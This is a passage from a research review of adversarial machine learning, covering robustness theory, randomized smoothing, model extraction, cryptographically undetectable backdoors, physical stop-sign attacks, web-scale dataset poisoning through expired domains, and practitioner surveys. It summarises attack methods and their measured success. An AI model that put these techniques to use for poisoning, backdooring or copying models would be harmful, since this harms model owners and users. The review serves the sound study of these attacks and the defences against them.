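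The formula applies to two clouds of noise, not to real pictures, so it cannot predict how many photographs a network needs. But the general conclusion fits a later result, in which adding millions of generated pictures greatly improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proved that, even with a clear gap between classes, robust learning of linear classifiers can still need more examples as the number of input values grows, when ordinary learning does not.

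### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that extending a region by a small distance can cover far more of a sphere in many dimensions than in three. If half of a globe is marked and the marked area is extended by a tenth of the radius, the extension adds only 5% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same extension leaves less than one seven-millionth of the surface unmarked. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how slowly a region can grow, shows that any other shape covering half the sphere would grow at least as fast.

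At most one class can cover more than half of the space. For any other class, the wrong labels cover at least half, so nearly every point is a short step from one of them. For pictures with values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random picture from such a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

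1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here *U* measures how concentrated the class's pictures are. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible pixel combinations and rises as they become more concentrated.

For evenly spread pictures, which would look like random noise, the formula makes adversarial examples practically certain at an L2 size of 1.74, equivalent to changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255. If a class instead uses only half of the range of each value, *U* is at least 2^3072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4, equivalent to changing every value by a third of the brightness range. For L∞ changes of 8/255, the result is below zero even for evenly spread pictures, so the theorem gives no information about the most common test.

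Having more pixels does not by itself make images more vulnerable to attack. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the attacker's budget grows in proportion. They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of the pictures. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs.

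*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a similar inequality to prove that convolutional networks of any fixed depth with random weights have adversarial examples. The result might not hold after training.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses another isoperimetric inequality to connect adversarial examples with random noise. Among regions that Gaussian noise is equally likely to hit, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability as they expand. So if a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33 standard deviations of a mislabelled picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used the same geometry to guarantee that no adversarial example lies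 within a certain distance of a picture.

Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, asks an ordinary network to label many such copies, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 size below

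R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ = 0.5 and the top class has a probability of at least 0.99, the runner-up has at most 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the picture. An attacker who alters the picture moves the whole cloud. If a network labels 99% of the original cloud correctly, the move causes the most errors when the network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. That boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16, to leave 99% of the original cloud on the correct side. Any shorter move leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side, so the most common label stays the same. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works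 for networks of any size. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the network.

The owner has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius.

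| Certified L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The radii are also small for pictures of this size. A perturbation of 1.16 spread evenly over 150,528 colour values changes each by less than one brightness step. The radius would have to be 6.1 to cover every L∞ change of 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget.

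A certificate does not cover changes beyond its radius, such as most stickers or a small rotation that moves every pixel. It guarantees that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. The program returns no label when the vote is too close, so an attacker who stays within the radius could push the vote towards a tie and often block an answer without causing a wrong one. The guarantee also takes the trained network as given, so it does not protect against changes to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended the idea to attackers who alter training labels, which requires a separate certificate.

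### Copying networks exactly

Model extraction attacks have succeeded, but Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying some small networks exactly takes an enormous number of queries. For example, a network might return zero unless *k* of its inputs all fall within narrow ranges, which together form a box. If each input can take 256 values, there are 256^k possible boxes, and each query that misses the right box rules out at most one. With *k* at 10, the attacker may need about 10^24 queries, although the network is only 30 units wide.

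They also proved that checking whether two networks always give the same output is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both, so no efficient general method is known. The proof builds a network that returns a non-zero value only if some of a given set of numbers add up to a target, a problem already known to be hard. For copies made by training, they cite a theorem about methods that learn from averages over many examples, as gradient-based training does. To learn a deep network with random weights, these methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth.

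These theorems do not rule out attacks on ordinary trained networks. An attacker has nothing to measure outside the hard network's box, but the output of a network trained on pictures normally has bends across much of the input space. An attack that calculates directly from these bends uses individual, precise answers, so the theorem about learning from averages does not apply to it.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated copying a neural network as a form of code-breaking. They recovered an MNIST network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using some 3 million queries. On any input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. The networks they copied with more than one hidden layer were much smaller, with at most about 4,000 weights, because the method left a plus or minus sign undecided for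 each unit, and a layer of 256 units has 2^256 combinations, far too many to try.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, with an attack whose number of queries and computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. For a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment tested only this step, not copying the whole network from scratch.

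Both attacks assume that the network's units are piecewise linear and that the attacker receives very precise outputs. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's design. Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their attack could miss a unit that almost never switches, but they expect the copy to remain very close to the original. The networks are also weak image classifiers by modern standards. Jagielski and colleagues trained simpler networks of a similar size on CIFAR-10, and the best reached 45.9% accuracy.

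Hiding a model's confidence scores protects it less than it once seemed to. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) showed that an attacker can recover deep networks from labels alone. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the attack is not always efficient. A single unit that is almost always on can block it, because observing such a unit switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. They proposed a cross-layer method to get around this. More recently, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) studied convolutional networks whose design the attacker does not know.

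### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers who plant backdoors often use "undetectable" more loosely, to mean that existing detectors miss them. In the paper, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key that lets her slightly change any input to get the answer she wants. For example, a bank's loan classifier might approve any application whose requested amount has certain last digits.

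A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors who can only send queries to the classifier cannot detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add such a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves differently from the original only when an input contains a valid signature in its small details. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. Seeing some backdoored inputs does not help an outsider make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training. Someone who can read the classifier's code might still notice the signature check.

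White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. The researchers proved it for two simple kinds of model. The first compares inputs with random wave patterns, called random Fourier features, and the second is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The trainer uses the prescribed method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector who could spot the tampering in the Fourier model could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Spotting it in the network would let the inspector find a planted clique, a tightly connected group hidden in a random web of links. Cryptographers believe both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

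Such backdoors would defeat attempts to certify a finished network as robust. Suppose a training method produced networks with no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, every input would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish the altered network from the original.

The white-box proofs do not cover the networks people normally use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they apply to single-layer models whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike the weights of trained networks. Another approach works for any network but needs a form of program scrambling that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach to modern convolutional networks and transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*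 (2026) uses a stronger form of undetectability, in which the honest and altered weights follow nearly the same distribution, so an inspector could not reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing power.

These proofs do not imply that the backdoors in the earlier experiments are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expected backdoors planted through poisoned data to usually leave traces, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction.

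### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption. According to *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (Inquisitr, 2026), an MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", and Anthropic found no practical threat to widely used schemes. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the current American encryption standards hold. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in the encryption used on the internet (MacDonald, *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*, 2026). The companies see no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic* (Chowdhary, 2026).

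The signature-based backdoor needs only one secure signature scheme of any kind, so a flaw in a particular scheme would not overturn the result. The proof for the wave model is more vulnerable. It concerns how computing time grows, so even an attack that is impractical today could undermine it. If the new attack solved the relevant lattice problems in polynomial time on a quantum computer, the proof would no longer rule out detection by an inspector with such a computer. If it only sped up a search that still took exponential time, the lattice assumption would survive. For inspectors with existing computers, that assumption still stands, though with less certainty than in 2022. The planted-clique assumption does not involve lattices.

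### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor that she cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed adding random noise to inputs, as in randomized smoothing, which works if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes can be. However, a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and adding enough noise to block it might make the classifier useless. Checking a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed method would also help, but only if the random numbers used in training are genuine, because a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with them alone. The customer could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly.

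In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without ever showing the model the suspicious input. Suppose each input is a list of zeros and ones, and the correct answer is whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. The customer flips a random selection of digits and asks the model about the altered list, then asks separately about a list with ones marking the digits she flipped. Combining the two answers gives the answer for the original list. Each list on its own is completely random, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random lists, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating the process with new random selections makes errors rarer.

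The method needs no access to the weights and works even against undetectable backdoors. But it works only if the correct answers follow a rule that lets the customer reconstruct one answer from others, and nobody knows such a rule for labels like "cat" or "stop sign".

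## Field tests on hosted services, physical objects and public data

Outside the laboratory, an attacker may see only the labels a company's model returns, may have to fool a camera with a printed image, or may have no obvious way to get pictures into a training set. Field tests show how much these obstacles hinder attacks.

### Digit classifiers trained by commercial services

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can train a substitute model starting from about a hundred pictures, rather than the large labelled collection that had seemed necessary. She has the hosted model label her pictures and trains a rough substitute on the answers. She then finds the changes to those pictures that would most affect the substitute's answers, has the hosted model label the changed pictures too, and trains the substitute again.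 Each round gives the substitute more information about where the hosted model switches from one label to another. Finally, she makes adversarial examples for the substitute and relies on transfer to fool the hosted model.

The researchers first tried the substitute attack on MetaMind, a company whose service automatically trained neural networks on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, without learning anything about its design. A substitute that started from 150 other MNIST digits was only 81.2% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the adversarial digits made with it. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was 67.0% accurate, and MetaMind's classifier misread 78.72% of the adversarial digits. A substitute can therefore produce adversarial examples that fool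 the original classifier even when it is much less accurate.

They repeated the attack on classifiers trained by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries for each. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The researchers never learned what kind of model Google used, but *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) helps to explain why the attack still worked. In its tests on MNIST, adversarial digits made for a logistic regression model also fooled a decision tree 87.42% of the time and a support vector machine 91.43% of the time. A neural network was harder to fool, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the digits made for other kinds of model.

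As in the extraction tests on Amazon and BigML, the researchers attacked models they had created in their own accounts, so they did not fool any other customer's system. The task was also easy for an attacker. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the range from black to white, even larger than in the early one-step tests on MNIST. Amazon's and Google's classifiers were about 92% accurate on unaltered digits, which is low for MNIST.

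Papernot and colleagues also tried to protect the Google classifier by adding adversarial digits to its training data, but the resulting classifier misread every adversarial digit. Proper adversarial training generates new adversarial examples as training goes on, which the service did not allow. They then trained their own network this way. The attack's success rate fell to 1.31% when training used the same perturbation budget as the attack, and was 38.54% when training used half that budget. All of these attacks took a single step, so the 1.31% probably overstates the protection.

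### Google Cloud Vision

Google also sold Cloud Vision, a finished product that it had trained on its own pictures to label almost any photograph. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that this is a much harder target than a classifier trained on a customer's images of digits. Nobody outside Google had a full list of Cloud Vision's labels. The number of labels it returned varied from picture to picture, and their scores were not probabilities.

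Their attack doesn't use a substitute model. It estimates the slopes by asking for the scores of many slightly different versions of a picture. Cloud Vision scores only the labels it lists for a picture, so the attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it look like the intended photograph while keeping that label on the list. The researchers started with a picture of a dog and ended with what looked like a photograph of skiers. Cloud Vision labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" and "snow".

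They published this one example and no success rate for the service. On their own ImageNet network, the attack produced a randomly chosen target label for 99.2% of pictures when the attacker saw all the scores, with a median of 11,550 queries. When she saw only the top label, it still succeeded for 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many. Clarifai, another company with a hosted image classifier, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so 2.7 million would have cost about $6,500 for a single picture.

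An attacker who prepares adversarial pictures on public networks needs far fewer queries to the target, but may fail more often. Ilyas and colleagues report that an earlier group attacked Clarifai without any queries, using several ImageNet networks as substitutes, and that only 18% of the pictures got the intended wrong label. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) combined public networks with queries. The attack searched for a perturbation that would fool 20 public networks at once, sent the result to the target, and used the target's output to reweight the networks for the next attempt.

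Cai and colleagues tried this on 100 photographs that Cloud Vision had labelled correctly, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. The top label changed for 91% of them after an average of 2.9 queries per picture, so a limit on queries would hardly hinder this attack. However, any change of the top label counted as a success, and Cloud Vision's labels overlap, so a change from "snow" to "winter" would have counted although both could be right. Cai and colleagues say that causing any wrong label is not challenging when there are many classes. On ImageNet networks, with a slightly larger budget, their method caused a wrong label for at least 99.8% of pictures, so the commercial product was only a little harder to disrupt than the laboratory models. They did not report an attempt to make Cloud Vision return a chosen label.

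Google can change the model behind the service at any time, so these results describe Cloud Vision in 2018 and 2022.

### Photographs of printed pictures

In the tests on hosted services, the attackers submitted exact digital files. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether perturbations still work after being printed and photographed. They printed altered and unaltered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight above them in normal indoor light. They cropped the pictures automatically and ran them through the same network they had used to calculate the perturbations. The table shows the network's accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack.

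| Attack | Altered pictures, digital files | Altered pictures, printed and photographed | Unaltered pictures, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The many-step attack was nearly perfect on digital files, but printing removed most of its effect and left it weaker than the crude one-step attack, which lost none. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks depend on subtle patterns that a printer and a camera destroy. In other tests, blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80–90% of the many-step perturbations, while changes in brightness and contrast did little. When pixel changes were limited to 2/255, even the one-step attack hardly worked when printed, with accuracy at 54.5% on altered pictures and 65.7% on unaltered ones.

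The researchers in the original experiment did not design the perturbations to survive printing and photographing, so their figures are a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the test with attacks that take account of how the network classifies the photographed prints, at perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, though the test used only six pictures. The same perturbations worked poorly as digital files because the attack had fitted them to the printer and camera. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the original experiment was also limited because the pictures were directly in front of the camera, with little variation in distance or angle.

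In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues printed colourful patterns on eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, in some cases a person the attackers had chosen. Unlike the glasses in the backdoor experiments, these worked on a network that nobody had tampered with. Kurakin and colleagues explain that Sharif's group could change only the pixels on the frames, though by a large amount, and designed the patterns to survive printing. The conditions were again favourable, with little variation in pose, distance or lighting.

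### The dispute over distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that physical attacks are mostly harmless because a car's camera sees a road sign from a constantly changing position. A perturbation might work at one distance, but the car would read the sign correctly in most other frames and so make the right decision.

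They perturbed photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a real sign. They then ran YOLO, an object detector, on these photographs. Unlike a classifier, which labels an already cropped picture, a detector has to find objects in a whole scene.

| Printed stop sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
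|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Many-step attack | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small perturbation | 34% | 33% |

At the greater distance, the perturbations had no effect, but the detector also missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack could do little further damage. In a second experiment, with perturbations made for a sign classifier, the one-step attack did more damage at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Lu and colleagues used attacks that were not designed for changing viewpoints, and they asked whether a perturbation could work from most positions. If not, they expected adversarial examples to become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

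In 2017, Anish Athalye and three colleagues 3D-printed small objects, including a turtle, with perturbations calculated to work across many simulated viewpoints. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, objected that simulations can miss real physical effects. They used both simulated changes and photographs of real road signs from different distances and angles, and searched for one perturbation that worked on average over all of them. They restricted it to the surface of the sign and to colours that a printer can reproduce. Some of the perturbations were stickers that looked like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing.

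The researchers tested each altered stop sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed some of the signs with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. They counted an attempt as a success only if the classifier gave the speed limit they had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Training signs | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
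|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling out words, like graffiti | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | German, with American stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Changes in distance and angle therefore do not reliably protect a classifier. Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly, though. With the black and white stickers, the American classifier's confidence in the speed limit was between 37% and 79%, and "stop" was usually second. The researchers also had advantages over a real attacker. They had built both classifiers and knew all the weights, and they cropped every picture by hand so that the sign was in the expected place. When they cropped at random, the rates for the chosen label fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still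 gave some wrong label at least 90% of the time.

The next objection was that a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that ordinary detectors still recognised the signs with stickers. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled both YOLO and another standard detector in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, in some cases with physical objects, though the perturbations had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues extended their own method to YOLO at about the same time. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker puts a sticker with faint dots on the camera instead of altering the sign.

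### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Unlike these tests, the one in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) targeted the software in a car that people can buy. The paper reports the first successful attack on such a system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the car in real driving. A result from one car is weak evidence about others, so Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), tested four recent models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States.

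Wang and colleagues used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, to try to stop the cars from reporting a sign at all. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. On ordinary research models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better. The team prepared each attack on two public detectors, without knowing anything about the cars' software, and drove past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They ran 30 tests, one for each combination of attack, detector, car and type of sign, with three attempts at each.

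In 28 of the 30, the car reported the sign every time, and in the other two it missed the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when they were transferred between research models in their original tests. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which still read altered speed-limit signs correctly. One of the attacks that worked on it had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. Another attack, which had originally worked on an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars. Success on research models was a poor predictor of which cars an attack would fool.

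Wang and colleagues found one likely reason. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reported the sign. These cars remember a sign they have recognised until they pass its location, so an attacker who wants to hide it has to fool the camera at every moment of the approach. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign throughout only 35% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

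The memory cannot explain all the failed attacks in the car park, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that was fooled had it. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own software must also have played a part. Slow driving may also have helped the cars by giving their cameras more time to recognise each sign.

Because a car remembers signs, an attacker who wants it to report a sign that isn't there needs to fool the camera only once. An attack with a 10% chance of working at each of ten independent moments would succeed at least once 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks on the cars, so their low success rate applies only to hiding signs. Their estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car sold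 by five brands and they tested one model from each of four.

### Control over public training data

Poisoning experiments usually start with the poisoned pictures already in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an outsider could put them there. The largest public image datasets contain hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the pictures themselves. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide what future users will download from it.

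In 2022 the researchers counted the pictures in each dataset that were hosted on expired domains and worked out how many an outsider with $1,000 could have controlled. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
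| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for what $1,000 would buy, between 0.02% and 0.79%. Older datasets were generally more exposed, because more of their domains had expired. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time. For $60 a year, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

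To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each and recorded the requests, returning only an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain can replace a picture but not its caption, so the researchers tested on their own computers whether replacing pictures is enough to poison a model. They replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it that links pictures to text. In 60% of their attempts, the model gave a target picture the wrong label they had chosen. In a similar experiment, poisoning made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen harmless picture more than 90% of the time. Each attack targeted a single picture, so neither tested a backdoor that works on many.

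To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found only one in Conceptual Captions 3M, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although they checked only a few thousand of the millions of domains with changed pictures.

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, began to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to check each picture against its hash and discard any that don't match. This stops the attack but can also discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still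 online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, though most had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures.

Publishing the codes also doesn't help unless people use them. PubFig and FaceScrub had included them before the study, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. Three large datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings had no codes.

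## Records of misuse and surveys of practitioners

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the public image datasets and found nothing malicious. Outsiders can rarely check for such attacks, because most companies publish neither their training data nor the queries their models receive. Evidence of real attacks therefore comes mainly from surveys of the people who build and protect these systems, from catalogues of incidents and, more recently, from companies that accuse competitors of copying.

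### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. They went through a list of attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

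| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Copying the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples in digital files | 2 |
| Adversarial examples on physical objects | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and began posting abuse within a day. Physical attacks may have come last because none of the organisations seemed to make cars or drones.

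Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 3 were protecting their models against such attacks. The other 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" next to malware and fraudulent emails. The researchers had asked which attack would do the most harm, so the answers to that question don't show how often each attack happens.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked people who work with machine learning, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists, whether anyone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Of the 139 who filled in the anonymous questionnaire, 24 (17.3%) said yes. From the descriptions, the researchers judged that only five of these cases were attacks on a model. Six were data breaches, four were ordinary security problems, such as hackers using a company's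 computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify.

Five respondents, about 4% of the total, described an attack on a model. Three of them described evasion. One said that job applicants had flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two respondents described poisoning. One gave few details, and the other said that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data and feared that automation would replace them, had delayed or sabotaged the work. In the replies that Grosse and colleagues quote, nobody mentions a calculated perturbation or a trigger.

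Another respondent, answering a different question, had seen users post varied comments to learn which ones the abuse and spam filters caught, then share what they found. Spammers were using much the same method twenty years earlier.

About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Those who dismissed a particular attack often said that outsiders could not reach their data or would gain nothing. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that low concern may be justified because companies give outsiders little access to their models, though this reasoning does not apply to a company that sells its model's answers to the public.

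More recent surveys add little. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with cybersecurity training were more concerned about these attacks. However, they surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023.

### What self-report cannot show

Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in their survey, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some said they were very concerned about it. Respondents who knew more about attacks on machine learning tended to worry more about them. Ratings of concern therefore partly reflect how alarming a description sounds and how much the respondent has studied the subject.

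The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, including one for users of a software package that tests models against attacks. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to take part because they knew too little or thought the topic didn't apply to them. The sample probably overrepresents people interested in the subject.

People can also report only what they have noticed, and a copied or backdoored model seems to work normally. They may dismiss a successful adversarial example as an ordinary mistake or, as the vehicle cases show, suspect an attack when the model has only made a mistake. The true share of people who have faced an attack could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

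### Demonstrations and incidents

Incident records are hard to compare unless everyone uses the same names for attacks. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* to standardize these names. For classifiers and other predictive models, the taxonomy groups attacks mainly by the attacker's goal and the stage at which the attack occurs.

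| Attack | NIST's category | Stage | What the attacker violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Evasion | In use | Integrity |
| Backdoors | Poisoning | Training | Integrity |
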